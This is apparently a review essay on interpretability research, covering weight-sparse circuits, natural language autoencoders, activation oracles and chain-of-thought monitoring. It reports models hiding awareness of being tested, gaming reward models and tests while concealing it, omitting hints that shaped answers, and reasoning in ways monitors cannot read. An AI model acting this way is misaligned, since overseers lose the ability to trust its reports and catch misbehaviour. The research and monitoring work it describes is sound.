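m · a + (1 − m) · ā

where ā is its average over the training text. A node that is switched off stays at this average, so it carries no information about the text at hand. A program then searches for the switch settings that minimise

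task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k is a constant. The researchers usually accepted a circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

This procedure, called pruning, tests whether a circuit is sufficient, since the circuit has to do the task with everything else switched off. To test whether it is necessary, the researchers switched off only the circuit, and performance collapsed. Averaged across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

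### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark uses an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens. The head compares a number from the current token (the query) with a number from each earlier token (the key) to determine where to copy from. It then copies a third number (the value).

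1. The opening quotation mark sets channels in its token's list that differ for single and double marks.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the end of the string, it finds the opening mark, ignores the words in between, and copies the type.
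4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them are not used in this task. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

A more surprising circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The model marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens scores 0.2, and a flat list with one scores 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its score falls to 0.05, which should make the model predict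 only one closing bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment should have the opposite effect, making the model predict two closing brackets for a flat list.

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the model made them. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram. But these are two of only three circuits that the team worked out by hand. Each took a researcher about a day, and the team chose them because they looked simple.

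### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with small models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" for a girl's name and "is" for a boy's. The model itself doesn't make these predictions, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, so pruning can assemble a circuit that the model never uses. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

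In another test, the model had to supply the final pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences about one male and one female character. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was not relying on that shortcut, since it was also right on 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender, but pruning often found a circuit that relied on it.

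Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, such as swapping any two activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. Their necessity test helps, but a necessary node can still do a different job in the full model than in the pruned circuit. The bracket predictions are less open to this criticism because the full model made the predicted mistakes.

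In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without pruning the model. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight counted as interpretable only if its rule also held on new text. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in Drori's were interpretable, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

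Most of the surviving weights in a sparse model therefore still lack a reliable short description. But even if Cammarata is right about neurons in ordinary models, the individual connections between those neurons are almost never readable, and the comparison shows that sparse training may make more connections readable.

### The price, and a bridge to ordinary models

Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The larger drawback is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

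Better software could only narrow the gap. The fast units in an Nvidia H100 chip multiply solid blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Weights scattered among zeros cannot use the fast units efficiently. The researchers conclude that nobody will train a leading model this way. They hope to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3 and learn from it what to look for in larger ones.

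The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. The training penalised inaccurate translations. It also ran hybrids that began in one model and finished in the other, and trained them to match the dense model's output. To test the bridges, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and changed the sparse model's channel for quote type to "single". When they used a bridge to apply this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the sparse channel corresponds to something in the dense model, though the dense model may still compute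 its answer by different steps.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) skips sparse training and rewrites each table of weights in a finished model as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. On GPT-2 Small, the rewritten model predicted text as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start, and making it took less than 1% as much text. But only about 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, so it is weak evidence about models as sparse as OpenAI's.

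### Other readable designs

Weight sparsity is one of many ways to build a readable model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* counts a design as readable in itself only if the model computes its output through the parts that people interpret, so that changing those parts changes the answer. It sorts these designs by five principles.

| Principle | Example | Main drawback |
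|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency: every operation has a clear mathematical meaning | Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input | Less expressive and slower to train |
| Concept alignment: internal variables match named concepts | Concept bottlenecks, which predict concepts first and the answer from them | Loses information that no named concept covers |
| Representational decomposability: separate parts of the activations hold separate factors | Backpack models, which add up fixed vectors for the senses of each word | Handles interacting senses poorly |
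| Explicit modularisation: a router sends each input to a few modules | Mixtures of experts | The routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity: training favours few connections or active neurons | OpenAI's weight-sparse models | Harder to train, and less expressive |

The survey warns that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, and that a sparse or modular structure does not guarantee that people can understand its parts.

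Limiting active neurons may be more efficient than limiting weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. A language model given a description of one of its neurons could correctly identify which passages activated that neuron 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would score 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to match its loss.

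The largest result comes from the company Guide Labs, which in August 2026 described a model with 8 billion parameters called Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then put a concept bottleneck just before the model's output, so that the score of each possible token *y* is exactly

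Σ (contribution of concept c to *y*) + remainder(*y*)

Extra terms in the training loss keep the concepts close to their labels and the remainder small. In experiments that varied the amount of computing 1,000-fold, this design lowered performance slightly. The drop did not grow as computing increased, and the measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

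One forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The design rules out concepts having no effect at all, because they are part of the sum that produces the output. But a variable labelled "medicine" could still carry other information, a problem that Madsen and colleagues call leakage and train against. The formula also covers only the last step. It can show that "medicine" raised the score of "aspirin", but not how the model determined that "medicine" applied, which was computed by an ordinary dense network. OpenAI's circuits trace the whole path from input to output, but for much simpler behaviour and in far smaller models.

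### Competition and growth

A readable design has to compete with unreadable ones. *Transparency Trichotomy* cites the "bitter lesson", the observation that the machine learning methods that make the best use of computation tend to win. Weight sparsity uses computation poorly because it wastes the fastest part of the chip, and a company that adopted it alone would fall far behind its rivals. Steerling's small overhead shows that not every readable design has this problem, but so far Steerling explains much less of the model's computation than weight sparsity does.

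A design can also stop being readable when it is trained harder. *Transparency Trichotomy* gives the example of an electronic circuit that a program evolved on a chip. People can normally read a circuit diagram, but this circuit needed a logic gate connected to nothing else, because it exploited physical effects that no diagram shows.

OpenAI's models show milder signs of the same problem. Training them on more text improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, described this as a challenge. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Leo Gao's Alignment Forum post (2025) about the work, asked how it would scale to the circuits that hold a model's high-level goals and principles, which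 presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated help to read them.

### A sparse circuit for a non-human concept

The bracket circuit suggests how a sparse network could help when a model uses a concept that people lack. The researchers call one of its channels "nesting depth", but its value is closer to the density of opening brackets in the text so far. The two are correlated on short lists, so anyone who labelled the channel from such examples would choose the familiar term. The researchers could tell from the connections what the model was calculating, and therefore where it would fail.

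People could define an unfamiliar concept the same way, by its inputs and what the model does with it. Suppose Cotra's neuron for a drug's side effects had only three inputs: age over 60, use of an antacid, and low fluid intake. Doctors would have no word for the combination, but they could write it down and test it on patients. In a dense network, the same neuron might have thousands of small inputs, and nobody could write a usable definition.

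This works only if the definition is short and uses familiar terms. If the side effects depended on 15 facts about the patient in a complicated way, even a sparse circuit might have hundreds of connections. People could understand each connection without being able to understand the whole circuit, as with Hilton's 432-parameter model. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

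Someone also has to suspect a regularity before they can write the task with known right answers that pruning starts from. The alternative is to start from the connections and work outwards. The researchers think this might be possible for the quotation circuit, which has 41 connections, but difficult for the bracket circuit, whose parts have about 1,500.

Steerling-8B offers less help here, because its designers chose its 33,000 labelled concepts to be ones that people recognise. It also has unlabelled concepts and a remainder for whatever neither set captures. A regularity without a human name would end up in these parts of the model, which the labels do not explain.

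## Turning activations into sentences

A specialist can read OpenAI's sparse models, if they can spend a day on each circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained copies of a language model to describe its activations in a few short passages of ordinary English. Their method works on models that weren't designed to be readable. People can read the passages without specialist knowledge, but it is hard to check whether they are true.

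### A round trip through text

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study.

1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation *h*, the list of numbers for one token at one layer, at a point in its prompt where a word would normally go. It then writes an explanation *z*.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the explanation and tries to work out the original numbers. Its output is R(*z*).

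Training minimises the average of

|*h* − R(*z*)|²

The reconstructor cannot recover an activation from text that contains no information about it, so the verbalizer has to put some information into the text. This needs no labelled examples, which is a large advantage because nobody knows what most activations mean. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |*h* − R(*z*)|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

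where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always answered *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always answering *h̄* gives an average error of 10 and the reconstructor's is 3, the score is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its weights affect the error only through the words it happens to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer tries out explanations and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Its reward is roughly

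−|*h* − R(*z*)|² − β × (drift from its original way of writing)

where β is a constant. The original way of writing comes from a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of thousands of text extracts and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and the researchers trained both halves of the autoencoder on these guesses. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores went up. The explanations are therefore readable because of the warm start and the penalty for drifting, and not because reconstruction requires it.

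### Testing the explanations

The researchers built autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They tested them on five tasks for which they could predict what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Scores on the tasks improved with training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the score for Opus 4.6 on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tasks even though its autoencoder explained the least variance, so explaining more variance does not mean that one model's explanations are more informative than another's.

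Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model reading only the original text would also do well on these tasks. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried harder ones. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, Qwen guessed better from explanations of its own activations than from the text. The explanations contained information that Qwen did not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so on these questions an autoencoder has less to add when the model is stronger.

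The strongest evidence comes from cases the researchers could check by other means. Some early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations contained references to Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect its training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English and left the response in the original language.

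They also edited explanations. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to mention a mouse, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This edit may only have introduced the word "mouse", so a second experiment used an edit that didn't contain the answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) implied that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, although the edit contained no number. The result is fragile, since the model's original behaviour did not recur on the public version of Opus 4.6.

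### Opus 4.6 and unspoken awareness of tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in invented situations, including one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model recognised the situation as a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing it. In one case from the blackmail test, explanations of Opus 4.6's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's own reasoning never mentioned such a suspicion.

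To measure this, the researchers obtained explanations for 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a transcript as "aware" if another model judged that at least one explanation referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the share of aware transcripts was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. In the destructive-coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

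Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. They compared tests with real use. They also used a direction in the activations that separates prompts announcing a test from prompts that don't. Pushing the activations along this direction raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like messages from real users. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

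Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these checks show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The objection seems right about the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts. It is less convincing about the direction, which came from prompts that explicitly mentioned testing. But pushing the model towards the idea of a test could put that idea into the explanations even if the model had not concluded on its own that it was being tested.

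The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many explanations are sampled. If one explanation in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, sampling 50 per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts, and sampling 200 would flag about 18%. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. It can also miss clear awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model *wrote* that it suspected a test, and the suspicion was missing even from the explanations for tokens next to those remarks.

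### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help an investigator. They reused a version of Haiku 3.5 from Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective audit. This model's training had included a fictional study of flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave those recipes higher scores. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of such habits.

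Without access to the training data, agents that could use an autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, while agents with other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3%. The text used to train the autoencoder did not mention the fictional study, so the information came from the model itself. The researchers placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model flaws, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Autoencoders at a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not their common cause.

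Compute also limits the method. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so it is impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Even so, Anthropic used autoencoders in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Bazzani and Mossing report that they are now common in pre-release audits.

### Other ways to get words from activations

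*Activation oracles* are models that answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive, what a hidden instruction was, or which words came just before an activation. They then tested the oracles on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. An oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat every earlier method.

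An investigator with a definite question would prefer an oracle, but the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may say yes because that sounds plausible, whereas an autoencoder that mentions Russian does so without being asked about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can also work out the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, so a right answer may not reveal anything about the model's processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a model could get from the input text.

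The *Jacobian lens* reads out single words. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to an activation *h* affects the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂*h*_last / ∂*h*

The method then scores every token in the vocabulary by W · norm(J · *h*), where W is the table the model normally uses to turn its last layer into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates what the model is generally disposed to output from what it happens to output in one text.

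Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, the small part of the brain's activity that, according to one theory, is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. This supports the finding about unspoken awareness of tests, and is stronger evidence in one respect, because the intervention changed the model's behaviour. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant, whether or not the comparison with the brain holds.

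The original lens gives every position in the 1,000 texts equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate J for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. The new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

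Transluce trains *explainers* on the results of interpretability experiments. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict what activates a feature, how replacing an activation changes the output, and which input words affect the answer. Researchers can check each prediction against a real experiment, which is a firmer standard than reconstruction, but the explainer can only learn answers that existing tools can supply. Transluce's *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by training one network to reduce activations to a short list of concepts and another to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list.

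Li and colleagues also found that models explain their own activations better than other models do. They scored descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's activations by how well they predicted the real activation patterns. The correlation was about 0.50 for descriptions by a trained copy of the same model, and only 0.13 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model's correlation rose to 0.34 when the researchers first taught it to translate between the two models' activations, so the advantage may come largely from the format of the activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model reads its own activations better because they are already in its representational space, and that this is not introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data.

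### How a false sentence earns a good score

An explanation can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with the Dallas example from Anthropic's circuit tracing. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, and a reconstructor might recover the activation equally well from either, but only the first helps a reader see how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Replacing Texas with California inside the model tests what role Texas plays in the computation, which the reconstruction score does not measure.

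*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how well an autoencoder can reconstruct activations when its explanations are false. It trained two autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One had a normal warm start, and the other had a warm start on text in which Claude was told to make every statement false. Their reconstruction scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68. A judge found 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had made the first one less accurate, lowering its share of plausible claims from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

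Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every warm-start description, it disappeared within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space and carried no information. Training is less likely to remove a false claim that varies with the activation, because such a claim can help the reconstructor.

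Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about people and other named things, and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim usually damaged reconstruction more than losing a false one. But the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers therefore read explanations for general themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens. Auditors most want to know how often explanations are wrong about the model's own reasoning, but all these figures cover only claims about the text it was reading, which anyone can check.

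In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in a released autoencoder's explanations with false ones, and detected a clear effect on reconstruction for only about 2% of these changes. The true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Even so, the result suggests that the reconstruction score depends mostly on the general subject of a text.

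The explanations might also contain a code that only the reconstructor understands. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information was probably not hidden in the exact wording or order. But these tests would miss a code that changes what the words mean. For example, if the verbalizer swapped "safe" and "unsafe" and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, the code would survive translation into French.

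Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proved that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let σ be any consistent, reversible relabelling of texts. If the verbalizer writes σ(*z*) and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling first, then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = R(*z*)

If the verbalizer and reconstructor consistently swap the meanings of words, every score stays the same, but a person who reads the words literally can be wrong every time. The drift penalty makes a wholesale swap unlikely, but smaller private conventions do occur. In Dingeto's toy experiments, all five ordinary training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Dingeto exposed it by substituting a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. Denamganaï used a similar test on two released autoencoders and found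 signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

A more direct test is whether explanations help a reader reject a false account. Denamganaï gave a language model an explanation and several accounts of the conversation it came from, only one of them true. The explanation closed 12% of the gap between chance and a perfect ranking for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. The transcript closed 92 to 100%. Identifying which conversation an explanation came from was much easier, which fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying and describing.

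Bazzani and Mossing tried adding a reward for true claims. When they applied it throughout training, the explanations became vague, since a hedged statement is rarely false. Applying it only for the last 50 steps made checkable claims considerably more accurate without much loss of detail. But they told the judge to ignore anything it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the reward does not directly improve the claims that most need improvement.

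Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating explanations as hypotheses and testing them in other ways. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for ordinary behaviour but not for hidden beliefs and goals, which have no independent test. Their claim is somewhat too strong, because the explanations about Russian also concerned something hidden, and they led researchers to training data that anyone at Anthropic could inspect. A hypothesis about a secret goal might also have consequences that researchers can check, though a claim without any would remain unverified.

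### Concepts that do not fit into words

An autoencoder forces everything through text, so it is a good place to examine what happens to non-human concepts. A nameless concept with a short definition, such as the three-input version of Cotra's side-effects neuron, can still get through. The difficulty begins with a regularity that has no description short enough for an explanation of a few hundred words. The verbalizer might then leave it out, substitute a familiar idea, or encode it in unrelated words that the reconstructor learns to interpret. In an invented example:

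| What the verbalizer writes | Share of the concept's variance recovered | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about it | 0% | Nothing |
| "Signs of fatigue", which has a correlation of 0.8 with the concept | 64% | A familiar idea that is only partly right |
| "A letter from a sailor", whenever the concept is present | 100% | Something false |

The 64% is 0.8², the share of variance that a simple linear prediction recovers. The code gets the best score even though it misleads the reader most. Training rewards a result that both an honest and a misleading system can achieve, as with the two reporters in the vault problem.

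The penalty for drifting makes codes less likely and keeps explanations readable, but it also discourages the verbalizer from inventing new vocabulary. The verbalizer's style comes from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, which are written in words people already use, and departing from that style lowers its reward. The penalty therefore pushes the verbalizer to describe unfamiliar concepts with the nearest familiar phrase.

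Reconstruction error sets a rough limit on one part of the loss. If a concept varies independently of everything the text describes, leaving it out adds to the unexplained variance, which is 20 to 40% for the Claude models. But that figure also includes details that did not fit into the explanation, mistakes by the reconstructor, and things the verbalizer could have described with more training. Variance explained rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so some of the shortfall is probably not due to the limits of language. Concepts that the verbalizer has encoded in a way readers cannot see also count as explained.

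Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose a concept is present in one activation in 1,000, and the square of its size is 5% of the total variance. It then accounts for

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.00005

of the total. A verbalizer that never mentioned it would lose 0.005 of a percentage point, which nobody would notice, even if the concept decided whether the model recommended a dangerous drug. Training has almost no reason to spend words on it. Bazzani and Mossing observed something similar with familiar concepts. As training continued, explanations became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem, while reconstruction kept improving.

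Researchers can separate some of these causes. If the score drops with an independent reconstructor, that suggests a private code, and if it rises when explanations can be longer, that suggests space was the problem. Researchers can also compare the text with a probe. Denamganaï trained one to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. The probe found this information in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. A hint is easy to put into words, so the limits of language don't explain the omission. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model. Other tools might detect the trigger even if the model cannot name it.

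The Jacobian lens has an even narrower bottleneck, since each direction it finds corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. Many may be routine, such as parts of speech or the length of a line, and people have words for these even if the model is not ready to output those words. To find out whether any represent non-human concepts, researchers would have to study features the lens was not designed to show.

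## What models write and say about their own reasoning

Anthropic had to train extra models to put Claude's activations into words, but language models also write about their reasoning without such help. Most leading models now produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and any of them will reply if asked why it gave that answer. Either kind of text could provide what a reader of Cotra's post called frankness. But a chain of thought can help the model reach its answer, while an explanation written afterwards only has to satisfy the person who asked for it.

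### Writing as working memory

A model calculates each token in a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The first layer can use an intermediate result from the last layer only if the model writes that result down and reads it back as input. Suppose a problem requires applying a rule 200 times, each time to the previous result, and a model with 40 layers can apply the rule once per layer. Without writing anything down, the model can apply the rule only 40 times. If it writes down the result after every 40 applications and continues from there, it can finish in five passes through its layers.

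*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, proposed that developers use monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. The proposal relies on the fact that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the most dangerous tasks, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, probably belong in this group. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning from habit, which helps a monitor but is less dependable.

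How much a chain of thought reveals also depends on how developers trained the model. If someone asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, the reasoning comes from a model that has learned to make all its text look helpful and harmless. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and don't train the reasoning before it to please a reader. The reasoning is informative partly for this reason, since it can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

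Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. Rewarding reasoning for being short or inoffensive might make it a less accurate record of how the model decides. Showing the reasoning to users could also create pressure to make it look safe, so Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation about whether to show it. They asked developers to agree on tests of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect what matters), publish the results, and consider them when choosing which version of a model to release.

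They did not claim that the text included all of the model's reasoning. A model can do the incriminating part in its activations, as Opus 4.6 may have done when it recognised that it was being tested but did not write this down.

### What swayed the answer

Experiments with hints had already measured how often models fail to mention something that influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, but they gave other reasons for choosing it and mentioned the pattern in only one of 426 explanations.

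In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Training Claude further with rewards for correct answers raised this rate at first, but it then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

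These results count against relying on a chain of thought to list everything that influenced an answer. They are weaker evidence against using it to monitor hard tasks, because a model can follow a hint with almost no reasoning and without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues objected that such tests do not separate what a model must write from what it tends to write. Changing the text can show whether the answer depends on it. If a model reaches the same answer after someone replaces a crucial step with a wrong one, it was probably not relying on that step.

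### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a second model another model's reasoning and asking it to detect something specific, such as whether the first model misbehaved or whether a change to the prompt influenced its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which describes the method, uses a score called g-mean²:

(share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

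OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. The paper found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than those that read the reasoning.

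GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The main reason was that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought. More of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others.

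One of those two is a medical version of the hint experiment. Adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. But Astra's final answers on this test cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A patient who read only the answer would therefore have learned more than before about what influenced it, although a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had less information about that influence.

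The wording had also become harder to follow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before its release, could generally understand its reasoning but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI did not think this was necessarily deliberate, and attributed most of the difference on these tasks to the monitor's threshold.

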